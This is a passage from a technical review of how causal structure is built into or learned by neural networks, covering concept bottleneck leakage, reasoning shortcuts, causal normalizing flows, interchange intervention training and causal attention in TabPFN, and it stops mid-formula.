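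De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function of the input, whatever graph it uses. In one test on simulated lung patients, they left smoking as the only concept for predicting breathlessness. An ordinary bottleneck was right 56.0% of the time, the graph model 70.8%, and a network without concepts 71.0%. Most of the graph model's advantage over the bottleneck must have come from its input-dependent weights, since one smoking score could not supply the missing information.

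Dominici and colleagues report a similar result on artificial data. Their model was right 85.0% of the time with all the relevant concepts and 85.5% with only a tenth of them. It represents each concept by a long vector calculated from the input, and that vector can hold a lot of information besides the concept.

The same bypass limits what the fairness experiments show. De Felice and colleagues labelled face photographs according to an invented hiring policy, in which being attractive could make an applicant "qualified", and qualified applicants with pointy noses "should be hired". They then fixed the "qualified" score and measured how much changing the "attractive" score affected the hiring prediction. The effect was zero in the graph model, but 11.8 percentage points in an ordinary bottleneck with a nonlinear final step.

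The zero follows from the wiring, because the only path from "attractive" to "should be hired" runs through "qualified". It applies only to the "attractive" unit, not to the applicant's appearance. The photograph still determines the weights in the hiring equation, so the model could favour attractive applicants even if the test shows no effect. Changing the photograph instead of the unit would reveal this bias.

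Dominici and colleagues also found that blocking the paths between two concepts removed the entire effect of one on the other in every dataset, and they acknowledge that the design guarantees this. In the celebrity photographs, the average effect before blocking was already only 0.04 in the model with a learned graph, compared with 5.58 in the ordinary bottleneck.

### Leakage through the concept scores

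Extra information can also pass through the concept scores themselves. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct label was always "no". A second network predicted from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but was right 69% of the time.

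The scores were informative because they were continuous. Suppose a 9 gets a score of 0.02 for "is a 4" and a 2 gets 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to infer that the 9 looks more like a 4 than the 2 does. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it partly shows where the image lies relative to the others. The scores carried this information even though the first network had trained without any information about odd and even numbers.

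Joint training can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concept units for only the first two. The answer depends on the third number only when the first two have different signs, so true concept labels allow an AUC of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two units must have carried information about the third number. Each unit could predict that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75.

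*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) examined which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept score. Its importance maps consistently highlighted areas outside the named body part, even when the model predicted the concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise found that a model can make a prediction about a part, such as the bill, without seeing it.

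The bird labels may explain much of this. Koh and colleagues replaced each bird's labels with the majority labels for its species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network that recognises a crow from its outline can then predict the wing colour without using the part of the image that shows the wings. High concept accuracy on these data therefore doesn't show that the network detects the features it names.

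### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, c stands for the yes-or-no concepts and ĉ for the continuous scores. In the example with three numbers, the two true concepts settle the answer in half the cases and leave a coin toss in the other half, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. If the scores settle every case, the leakage is also 0.5 bits.

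*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about other concepts from leaked information about the answer. It also counts a path that bypasses the concepts as a source of leakage. By that standard, the input-dependent weights and vectors in the causal graph models can leak information even if every concept score is accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that representing a concept by a vector instead of a single score tends to increase leakage.

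*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that, with leakage, a concept's score is no longer simply the probability that the concept is present. A score of 0.8 for "bone spur" might partly reflect the severity of the arthritis, so a doctor who corrected it to 1 could change the prediction in an unintended way.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the answer would have stopped the leakage in the experiment with 4s and 5s, where all the rounded scores should be 0. But rounded scores can still leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the images. Ten of these concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of image. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

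Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies, and neither fully worked. A spare unit for missing information did not reliably capture the missing concept, and concept units trained to be uncorrelated could still carry information about one another. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) changes the training objective instead, using mediation analysis to separate a concept's own effect on the output from the effects of concepts that occur with it.

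### When a correct rule leaves the concepts undetermined

Some models use a fixed logical rule to get from the concepts to the answer. Their designers usually train them only on the answers and expect the rule to force the concepts to be right. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that these models often learn reasoning shortcuts instead, which are sets of concepts that fit the training answers as well as possible but do not match the true concepts.

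Under the rule y = c₁ XOR c₂, y is 1 if the two concepts differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reverses both concepts turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (1, 1) into (0, 0). The reversed concepts still give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so more data cannot reveal that both names are wrong in every case.

In the chain X → M → Y, the fixed equation Y = 2M did determine M, because each value of Y comes from only one value of M. With XOR, each answer comes from two pairs of concepts. Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the resulting solutions. If g stands for the true concepts, α(g) for the network's version of them and β for the rule, the formula counts every mapping α for which

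β(α(g)) = β(g)

for all combinations g in the training data. For XOR, each of the four combinations has two pairs that give the right answer, so there are 2⁴ = 16 solutions, of which 15 are shortcuts.

The number of solutions falls if each concept has its own network that receives only its own part of the input, such as one of two pictures. The network for c₁ then cannot respond to c₂, so the only remaining solutions are the correct one and the one that reverses both concepts. The table applies the formula to several kinds of additional training.

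| What the training checks | One network sees everything | One network per concept |
|---|---|---|
| XOR answers | 16 | 2 |
| XOR answers and reconstruction of the concepts' values | 4 | 2 |
| XOR and AND answers | 4 | 1 |
| XOR answers and a label for c₁ in one combination | 8 | 1 |
| XOR answers and a label for c₁ in all four combinations | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction requires the network's concepts to retain enough information to recover the true combination. This excludes solutions that merge different combinations, but it allows one that flips both concepts' values, since flipping loses no information. The AND rule excludes that solution because it gives 1 only if both concepts are 1, so flipping both makes some answers wrong. The rule still allows a network that processes the whole input at once to swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), because AND gives 0 for both.

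If each concept has its own network, a single correct label for c₁ is enough to determine both concepts, whereas one network for everything requires a label for every combination. Labels and separate networks can therefore partly substitute for each other, but separate networks without labels still leave the concepts' names ambiguous.

Shortcuts also depend on the training data. If the data include only cases in which the two concepts are equal, two networks that always output 0 also give the right XOR answer. In general, shortcuts disappear when the rule, the data, the training objective and the network's design together leave only one solution. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that changing the network's design alone cannot generally prevent shortcuts, and that they are hard to detect without concept labels. Preventing them reliably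 and efficiently remains an open problem.

Shortcuts can be dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can label pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. If an engineer then installs the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might also ignore pedestrians.

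*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries, which are changes to the concepts that leave every rule satisfied. Reversing both inputs is a symmetry of XOR, and swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" is a symmetry of the rule for stopping. A designer can look for these symmetries before training a network.

### What comes from the labels and what from the graph

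Koh and colleagues tested the concept labels without the bottleneck by training an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, so its answer did not have to depend on them. Its error on the knee task was 0.425, so the labels alone produced about 70% of the bottleneck's small improvement over an ordinary network trained without them. On the bird task, it had the lowest error rate of any model, 16.2%. The bottleneck's main benefit was that users could correct the concepts.

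Even that benefit depends on how much weight training gives the concept labels. Koh and colleagues kept the bottleneck in the knee model but reduced λ, which sets that weight, from 1 to 0.01. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones then made the answers slightly worse, because the units no longer matched their names well enough for corrections to work.

In the closest comparison for the graph, De Felice and colleagues trained an unrestricted network to predict the same concepts and answers as their graph model. Average accuracy over the concepts and the answer was within half a percentage point for the two models on eight of nine datasets. The exception was a simulated weather dataset, where the graph model was right on 71.9% of labels and the unrestricted network on 66.3%. Bottlenecks without a causal graph reached about 70% there, so the graph added at most about two points.

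Altering the arrows while keeping the concept labels unchanged barely affected the accuracy of the answer. Connecting all the concepts directly to the answer, as in an ordinary bottleneck, lowered accuracy by at most 2.7 points on five datasets, which is within the variation between runs. The graph should matter most for spreading corrections, but these tests did not measure whether corrections still spread usefully through the altered graphs.

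The labels therefore account for nearly all of the measured agreement between units and their names, although they do not prevent leakage. The graph determines which other concepts a correction can change. De Felice and colleagues found the clearest benefit with coloured digits. All odd digits were green in training, but all even digits were green in the test, and every model made the expected mistakes. Correcting the digit's identity raised the graph model's accuracy at telling odd from even to about 90%, a larger improvement than in any of the other concept models. All of these models had the same labels, but only the graph model had no arrow from colour to parity. Causal discovery had included that arrow, and the language model removed it.

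## Generative models wired by a known causal graph

The theoretical case for building a causal graph into a network is strongest for generative models, which learn to produce every variable in a dataset instead of predicting a single answer. Given the right graph and a few further assumptions, such a model can calculate the effect of an intervention that nobody has carried out. Passively collected data alone can't guarantee a correct result, however much of it there is.

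### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model calculates each variable Vᵢ from its direct causes PAᵢ and outside influences Uᵢ, using an equation of the form Vᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). It also specifies a probability distribution for the outside influences. If two variables share an outside influence, they have a hidden common cause. Observing that X = 1 selects the cases in which X happened to be 1, whereas the hard intervention do(X = 1) sets X to 1 in every case.

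Suppose someone keeps a record of exercise and sleep for 100 days:

| | Slept well | Slept badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercised | 40 days | 10 days |
| Did not exercise | 10 days | 40 days |

This person slept well on 80% of the days with exercise. Exercise may improve sleep, or good sleep may leave more energy for exercise. A model can reproduce the table exactly with an arrow from exercise to sleep or with one from sleep to exercise. But if the person starts to exercise every day, good sleep should follow on 80% of days under the first graph and on only 50% under the second, in which exercise has no effect on sleep. Another 10,000 days of records would make the percentages more precise but would not show which graph is correct.

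### Neural causal models

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied whether a sufficiently powerful network could overcome this problem. Their neural causal model gives each variable its own network, which receives the values of that variable's direct causes and some random numbers between 0 and 1. If two variables have a hidden common cause, their networks share some of these random numbers. To simulate do(X = 1), a researcher replaces X's network with the constant 1 and runs the others as before.

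Xia and colleagues prove that neural causal models can represent any structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values and whose graph has no loops. They can reproduce the effects of interventions as well as counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. But Xia and colleagues also prove that for almost every such system, a neural causal model can match the observations perfectly and still be wrong about interventions. Larger networks don't help, because the observations don't contain the missing information.

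The graph supplies some of that information. If it is correct and the variables have no hidden common causes, every model that follows the graph and matches the observations correctly predicts the effect of every intervention. For example, if the arrow runs from exercise to sleep, the only possible answer is 80%.

Hidden common causes weaken this guarantee. For example, exercise may improve a person's sleep, but a relaxed day may also lead to both exercise and good sleep. Suppose the person exercised on 50 of 100 days and slept well on 40 of those 50. Nobody knows how they would have slept if they had exercised on the other 50 days, so exercising on all 100 could have led to good sleep on anywhere from 40 to 90 of them.

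Xia and colleagues find the range of possible effects by training two models that both fit the data, one with the lowest possible effect and one with the highest. If the two effects match, the graph and the observations determine the answer. With unlimited data and perfect training, this test always agrees with the do-calculus, the standard rules for working out by hand whether an effect can be determined. In practice, the researcher has to decide how small a gap between the two effects counts as a match.

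The same ambiguity affects ordinary image classifiers. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained networks on 60,000 images of coloured digits in which the hue of the ink depended on the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases. Hue-based labels differed from the shape-based labels equally often.

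### How masks multiply through layers

A designer can use one network with masked weights instead of training a separate network for each variable. Chen and colleagues showed that the product of the masks counts the paths from each input to each output, so it must have zeros wherever the graph has no arrow. Choosing masks that meet this condition over several layers takes some care.

Take the chain x₁ → x₂ → x₃. The matrix A has a row for each variable that the network predicts and a column for each variable it can use. It has a 1 in row 2, column 1 and another in row 3, column 2, and zeros elsewhere. An obvious design for a two-layer network would use A as the mask in both layers and also let each variable connect to itself. The paths through the network are then

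(I + A)(I + A) = I + 2A + A²

where I is the matrix of self-connections. The term I lets the network predict each variable by copying it. The term A² has a 1 in row 3, column 1, so x₁ can reach the prediction of x₃ through a hidden unit, although the graph has no arrow from x₁ to x₃.

To avoid both problems, Chen and colleagues first copy the rows of A into the first mask, so that each hidden unit receives only the direct causes of one variable. They then start the second mask with every connection and remove those that would complete a forbidden path. With four hidden units, two receive only x₁ and two receive only x₂. The prediction of x₂ keeps its connections to the first pair, and the prediction of x₃ keeps its connections to the second pair. The product of the masks is 2A, so each arrow in the graph has two paths and there are no other paths. For a deeper network, they split the second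 mask in the same way.

Vowels, Rochat and Akbari (2024), in *CaTs and DAGs*, use a simpler rule for fully connected networks, with A in the first layer and I + A in later ones. This prevents copying, but by the same arithmetic the paths are A + A², so x₁ can still reach the prediction of x₃. They treat such indirect influences as valid, and x₁ does affect x₃ through x₂. But when x₂ is set to a fixed value, x₁ should no longer affect x₃, and this network's prediction of x₃ could still depend on x₁. Their Transformer avoids this problem because every layer takes its keys and values from the original inputs instead of from tokens that have already mixed.

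### Causal normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a reversible network that converts data x into noise u with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve. Running it backwards turns random noise into new data. Training maximises the probability of the observed data,

log p(x) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂x)|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the data. In a causal flow, each noise variable plays the part of Uᵢ in a structural causal model.

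Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, illustrate the design with the chain

x₁ = u₁,  x₂ = 2x₁ + u₂,  x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃

Each variable's noise can be calculated from that variable and its direct causes alone, as in u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂. The reverse calculation, x₃ = 6u₁ + 3u₂ + u₃, also involves the noise of every earlier variable. A single masked layer that maps data to noise can therefore follow the graph exactly.

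Adding a second layer can break this. Suppose the first layer calculates z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ − x₁ and z₃ = x₃ − x₂, and the second calculates u₃ = z₃ − 2z₂. Both layers obey the mask, but together they give

u₃ = x₃ − 3x₂ + 2x₁

which contains x₁. Training would have to remove the extra term. Javaloy and colleagues found that a single layer with the full graph outperformed the other designs they tried, and their software library still used one masked layer by default in 2026, according to *Learning Causal Normalizing Flows from Incomplete Data via Observed-Data Likelihood* (2026).

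Such a flow can answer counterfactual questions. If x = (1, 3, 10), the noise is (1, 1, 1). To find out what would have happened if x₂ had been 5, the researcher keeps the other noise values and recalculates the later variables. Here, x₁ stays at 1 and x₃ becomes 3 × 5 + 1 = 16.

Javaloy and colleagues also show that, in theory, a flow needs only the order of the variables, not the full graph. Their result assumes smooth, reversible functions, no loops and no hidden common causes. Any two models that follow the correct order and match the observations can then differ only in how they label each noise variable, for example in its scale. The full graph still helps in practice because data are limited and training is imperfect.

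This is the best theoretical argument for coarse priors such as DNA before RNA before protein. But cells have feedback loops and many unmeasured influences, so the assumptions do not hold for them.

### Comparisons with ordered networks

Javaloy and colleagues compared their flow with CAREFL, an earlier flow that enforces only the order of the variables. The two matched the observations equally well on three simulated systems, but their counterfactual errors differed:

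| Simulated system | Full graph | Order only |
|---|---|---|
| Three variables, every possible arrow | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Four variables | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Nine variables in two chains | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The first system is a useful check on the other two because its graph contains every arrow the order allows. The full graph therefore adds nothing, and the small difference there must come from chance or another feature of the models, such as CAREFL's extra layers. The improvement with nine variables is larger and more likely to come from the graph, since the order alone permits many false connections.

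Chen and colleagues also compared a masked flow with CAREFL on simulated systems of 5 and 10 variables. The masked flow predicted the effects of interventions more accurately at every training set size, and its counterfactuals were also more accurate. In all these experiments, the researchers knew the true graph because they had written the equations themselves. The approach still depends on someone supplying the graph. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) stresses this about its own design, which can approximate any structural causal model that fits a given graph.

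### What happens when the graph is wrong

Vowels and colleagues gave their Transformer one correct and two incorrect graphs of a simulated system. They measured its errors in predicting an outcome and in estimating how much a treatment changes that outcome.

| Model | Prediction error | Error in treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | 1.004 | 0.058 |
| One arrow missing and one reversed | 0.557 | 1.382 |
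| Graph implied by ordinary machine learning | 0.555 | 2.314 |
| Ordinary Transformer without a graph | 0.615 | 2.379 |

The model with the correct graph was the worst at prediction and by far the best at estimating the treatment effect. (The paper's text says that the correct graph also gave the lowest prediction error, but its table shows the opposite.) A model can often predict better by using information that doesn't belong in a causal explanation. For example, how tired someone feels today is a good predictor of how they slept last night, even though it didn't affect their sleep.

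Anyone who chose among these graphs by predictive accuracy would therefore reject the correct one. Most of the comparisons between cancer models, and between river models, measured only predictive accuracy, so a tie does not rule out that one model predicts interventions better.

A partly wrong graph can still be better than none. *Joint Treatment Effect Estimation from Incomplete Healthcare Data* (2026) tested a causal flow on partly simulated medical data. The flow had a bias ratio of 0.517 with an incomplete graph and 0.883 without a graph (lower is better).

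*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) reports a reversed-order control, which the work on cells and cancer lacks. The researchers trained models to edit images of handwritten digits whose colour, thickness and brightness depended on one another in known ways. When a user changes one property, the causal version updates only the properties affected by that change. A second version updates every related property, whether cause or effect, and a third leaves all other properties fixed.

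In one dataset, the digit determined the colours of both the foreground and the background. Only the causal version did well both when the digit was changed and when the foreground colour was changed. When the digit changes, the foreground colour should change too. The foreground colour's log-likelihood under the true rules (higher is better) was −1.51 in the causal version, −1.52 in the version that updates everything related, and −2.56 in the version that leaves everything else fixed. When the foreground colour changes, the background should stay the same. In this case the causal version scored −1.14, the version that leaves everything else fixed scored −1.15, and the version that updates everything related scored −2.12.

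The researchers then reversed the arrows in a causal model of another dataset and trained the reversed model on the same data. In every test, its score fell to that of the worse of the two alternatives. This is expected, because intervening on a variable in the reversed model changes its causes instead of its effects. The experiment shows that the direction of the arrows matters for interventions, but it doesn't test whether hidden units are easier to interpret.

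Direction mattered much less when Ibrahim and colleagues used the models to create extra chest x-rays for training a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs. The original training data contained a misleading link between fluid and the patient's sex, which the new images were meant to counteract. The classifier's average AUC rose from 0.7890 to 0.8065 with the version that leaves other properties fixed, 0.8215 with the one that updates everything related, and 0.8233 with the causal one. Most of the gain over the first version therefore came from knowing which variables are related, and knowing the direction added only 0.0018.

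The edited x-rays did differ. Changing whether a patient had fluid around the lungs also changed the patient's apparent age, by an average of 9.7 years in the version that updates everything related and 3.8 years in the causal version. A doctor who wanted to see the same patient without the fluid would need the causal version, even though it hardly helped the classifier.

### Masks that training can learn

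If nobody knows the graph, a network can learn its mask along with its other weights. *Mask2Cause* uses one table of gates between variables for all its attention layers and heads, and penalizes open gates. The gates still open after training are the model's estimate of the graph, so no separate read-out is necessary. With several layers, however, information from x₁ can still reach x₃ through x₂ when the direct gate is closed, as in the masked networks above.

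Which arrows the model finds also depends on the training objective. Some causes change how much a variable fluctuates without changing its average. The protein Crabp2a, for example, affects fluctuations in the level of retinoic acid but not the average level. On simulated data with only such causes, the model identified the arrows perfectly (an AUC of 1.000) when it was trained to predict both the average and the spread. With the same attention mechanism but trained only to reduce squared error, it had an AUC of 0.521, about the same as guessing.

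A learned arrow means that one variable's past helps predict another. It can be read as causal only under further assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes. In one simulated linear system, a hidden common cause raised the scores for false arrows between the variables it affected.

### When the variables are hidden

In all these models, the variables in the graph are known and measured. We know the unit for x₂ represents x₂ because its value comes from the data. The pathway units in a cancer model and the soil water in a river model are not measured, so the guarantees for neural causal models and causal flows do not extend to them.

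A disentangled representation stores each underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position, in a separate unit. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that if the factors are independent, infinitely many other sets of variables mix all the factors together and still produce exactly the same data. Without further assumptions about both the model and the data, no method can tell which set is right.

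For example, let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These two are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so a network can store them in place of z₁ and z₂ and still generate the same images.

Real data may have structure that favours the unmixed solution, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

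Data from several environments can remove some of this ambiguity. If the variance of z₁ rises to 4 in a second environment while that of z₂ stays at 1, the covariance of a and b becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. They are no longer independent, so the requirement that units be independent in both environments rules them out. If both variances rise to 4, however, the covariance is (4 − 4)/2 = 0, and the mixed units remain possible because neither factor's variance has changed relative to the other's.

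According to Joshi and colleagues, recovering hidden causal variables typically requires data from several interventions on them. They give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, a 2025 method that learns from pairs of samples that differ in some concepts. It provably recovers those concepts, apart from their order and scale. But if the sentiment and the topic of a text always change together, the method cannot separate them. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) studies hidden variables whose causal graph is already known, and it also relies on several datasets. Where labels for the hidden variables exist, training on them, as concept bottleneck models do, is a more direct solution.

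Researchers can also use interventions to find out what an already trained network represents. Khanzadeh and colleagues start with a list of candidate explanations. They repeatedly choose an edit for which the candidates predict different responses from the network, and discard those that predicted the wrong response. At the end, the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every other permitted edit, and these predictions are correct if the true explanation was on the original list. For the networks trained on coloured digits, this took 13.6 edits per image on average.

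That condition can fail without warning. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could still certify a wrong account of that unit. Twenty more randomly chosen interventions refuted 69% of these certificates.

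## Getting structure from training instead of wiring

Khanzadeh and colleagues intervened on trained networks to find out what they represent. Researchers can also intervene during training. They change something inside the network, work out what the answer should then be, and train the network to give that answer. This can produce causal structure in a network with ordinary wiring.

### Training on swapped activations

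Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced this method as interchange intervention training. The designer writes a small causal model of the task, often a short program, and chooses a group of units in the network to stand for each of its intermediate variables. To train the units for a variable V, the researcher

1. runs the network on one input, the source, and saves the activations of V's units;
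2. runs it on a second input, the base, with the saved activations in place of the ones it would have computed;
3. makes the same swap in the causal model, taking V from the source and everything else from the base, and notes the answer;
4. adjusts the network's weights to bring its answer closer to the causal model's.

Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

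Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂,  h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. The sum is 1.05 for the input (1, 1) and at most 0.55 for the other inputs, so the network is always right. In the causal model, V₁ is a copy of x₁, V₂ is a copy of x₂, and the answer is "true" if both are 1.

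With (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the base, swapping V₁ gives the causal model V₁ = 1 from the source and V₂ = 1 from the base, so its output is "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so its output is "false". No ordinary input produces this pair of activations, so ordinary training would never reveal the mistake. The network gets 6 of the 32 possible swaps wrong, for an interchange accuracy of 81.25%. After one training step on this source-base pair, it gets all 32 right.

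That step left both weights of 0.05 unchanged, so h₁ still responds slightly to x₂. An interchange accuracy of 100% therefore shows only that any leakage is too small to change an answer.

The method also doesn't determine how a unit encodes its variable. In the chain X → M → Y, a network that stores −3M + 2 instead of M would still pass every swap, because the swapped-in value is encoded the same way.

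### Three benchmarks

The first benchmark uses pictures made of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. For example, 0 to 3 means the top-right digit. The test pictures contain digits in positions where they never appeared during training. Geiger and colleagues trained a standard image network in several ways:

| Training | Correct answers on test pictures | Interchange accuracy on test pictures |
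|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Standard, plus labels for all four digits | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Extra pictures made by swapping digits | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Swapped activations | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Swapped activations, plus digit labels | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Swapped activations, same position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement came from practice with digits in new positions, as the last row shows. The successful versions could move a digit's activations to another position, so the network could practise with a 2 in the top right even though no training picture had one there. Swapping digits in the pictures themselves is a simpler way to give the same practice, and swapping activations did only three percentage points better.

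The wiring also contributed, because the network's early layers combine only nearby pixels, which gives each quarter of the picture its own region of units. Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to the region for its quarter, and assigning the digits to later layers did not work. Even standard training gave an interchange accuracy of 88.8% on the training pictures.

On the second benchmark, a network receives a command and a map and must produce the steps to an object. Swapping activations raised accuracy on new combinations involving size from 41.7% to 65.7%, and adding labels for the intermediate variables raised it to 74.8%. Accuracy on new directions remained low, at 0.3% with swaps alone and 14.7% with swaps and labels.

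In the third benchmark, BERT, a pretrained language model, had to predict whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The causal model first computes how the verb phrases of the two sentences are related, then uses this to determine how the whole sentences are related. Training on extra sentences made by exchanging phrases produced perfect answers but very low interchange accuracy. Training on swapped activations brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy to nearly 100%, provided that the units for the verb phrases were in layer 6 or later. This benchmark shows most clearly that networks with the same wiring and nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they follow a causal model. However, the comparison favours training on swapped activations, because that method trains interchange accuracy.

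In all three tasks, Geiger and colleagues knew a program that gives the right answer after every swap. But for a cell or a river, the answers would only be as good as the designer's causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes and points out that the result can also depend on which units the designer assigns to which variable.

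### Modules that do something other than their names suggest

A module is a part of a network with its own weights, and a designer can give each module one step of a task. To check the sentence "there are two black dogs", a network might use one module to find dogs, another to keep the black ones and a third to count them. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) compared each module's output with the step it was named for, using questions about photographs and about text.

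The modules often did something other than what their names described, even in networks that answered well. Training only on the final answer allows this, because the count will still be right if the first module picks out only the black dogs and the second passes them on unchanged. Extra training on the intermediate steps, together with changes to some of the modules, made the outputs match the names much better and reduced accuracy only slightly. As with concept bottlenecks, supervision gave the modules much of their meaning.

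Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied modules without names. They generated data from several rules, each of which combines two numbers in a different way, and told the network which rule applied. Suppose the numbers are 1 and 2. If the rule is addition, the answer is 3, and if it is multiplication, the answer is 2. A modular network adds up the outputs of its modules,

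ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + …

where p₁ is the share given to module 1. Ideally, each module would learn one rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four designs:

- a single large network;
- modules whose shares depend on both the numbers and the rule;
- modules whose shares depend only on the rule;
- modules that the researchers assigned to the rules in advance.

The second design did only slightly better than the single network. Assigning the modules in advance helped more, especially when there were many rules. Without this assignment, the modules often failed to specialise. In one example, one module was never active while another handled two rules. The wiring allows this because every module receives input indicating which rule applies, and can therefore learn several.

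The single network could in principle compute anything the modular ones could, so it did worse because of what it learned in training. But Mittal and colleagues used new data at every training step, so the experiments don't show how much modules help when data are scarce.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues later proved, in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (2024), that under certain conditions a network can identify the hidden modules behind a set of tasks without seeing every combination of them. The guarantee holds only up to a linear transformation, which can blend two modules together. Specialisation isn't enough either, since the slots in Xun's language model specialised but hardly affected its answers.

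### Causal graphs inside a model for tables

TabPFN is a Transformer that predicts one column of a table from the others. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables generated from many different structural causal models, so its wiring cannot encode the causal graph of any particular table. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026) examined whether its attention still follows the graph. They generated 300 linear and 300 nonlinear systems, each with 5 to 12 variables, and recorded the amount of attention from the target column to each of the others.

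Attention was a poor guide to the target's direct causes in the first four of the twelve layers, then improved sharply. On linear systems, the AUC for telling direct causes from other variables reached 0.94 near the end of the network for categorical targets and 0.98 for numerical ones. In the ninth layer, a direct cause received an average weight of 0.226, compared with about 0.08 for an indirect cause or an unrelated variable. The weights did not show whether a cause raised or lowered the target.

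These results are weaker evidence of causal structure than they look, because the target was always the last variable in the graph and so had no effects among the other columns. Its direct causes were therefore exactly the variables needed to predict it well, and a model that attended to useful predictors would produce the same pattern. If the target were in the middle of the graph, its effects would help to predict it too, just as today's tiredness helps to predict last night's sleep. Testing TabPFN on such targets would show whether its attention distinguishes causes from effects.

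For arrows between the other columns, single attention heads did little better than chance, with an average AUC of about 0.52. A probe that combined all six heads in a layer reached 0.60 to 0.68. The heads together therefore carry some information about these arrows, but nobody could read it from one attention map.

In *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, Swelam and colleagues (2025) kept TabPFN's weights fixed and trained a second network, the decoder, to predict whole causal graphs from TabPFN's internal activations. The decoder's AUC came close to that of AVICI, a network trained specifically to infer causal graphs. Precision fell as the number of variables grew.

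The decoder had 3.6 million weights and trained on millions of tables with known graphs, most of them including data from interventions, so it could have learned much of the task by itself. To check, Swelam and colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly initialised TabPFN, with activations from before its main layers, and with a copy trained to predict badly. The normal version gave the best graphs, and its middle layers worked better than its first or last ones. This is good evidence that pretraining adds causal information. But the design of the decoder mattered about as much, and, as with any probe, TabPFN itself may not use the information.

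Interventions can test what the model uses. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) removed attention heads from a later version of TabPFN and copied activations from one run into another. On two synthetic datasets, removing one head had a much larger effect than removing any other, although the layer where the effect peaked differed between the datasets. This locates an important part of the computation but does not show that the computation follows a causal graph.

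### What the theorems assume

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* proves that a model that forecasts time series well enough contains the causal graph. For a variable x and one past value z, the paper defines

H = average of (∂ log p(x | past) / ∂z)²

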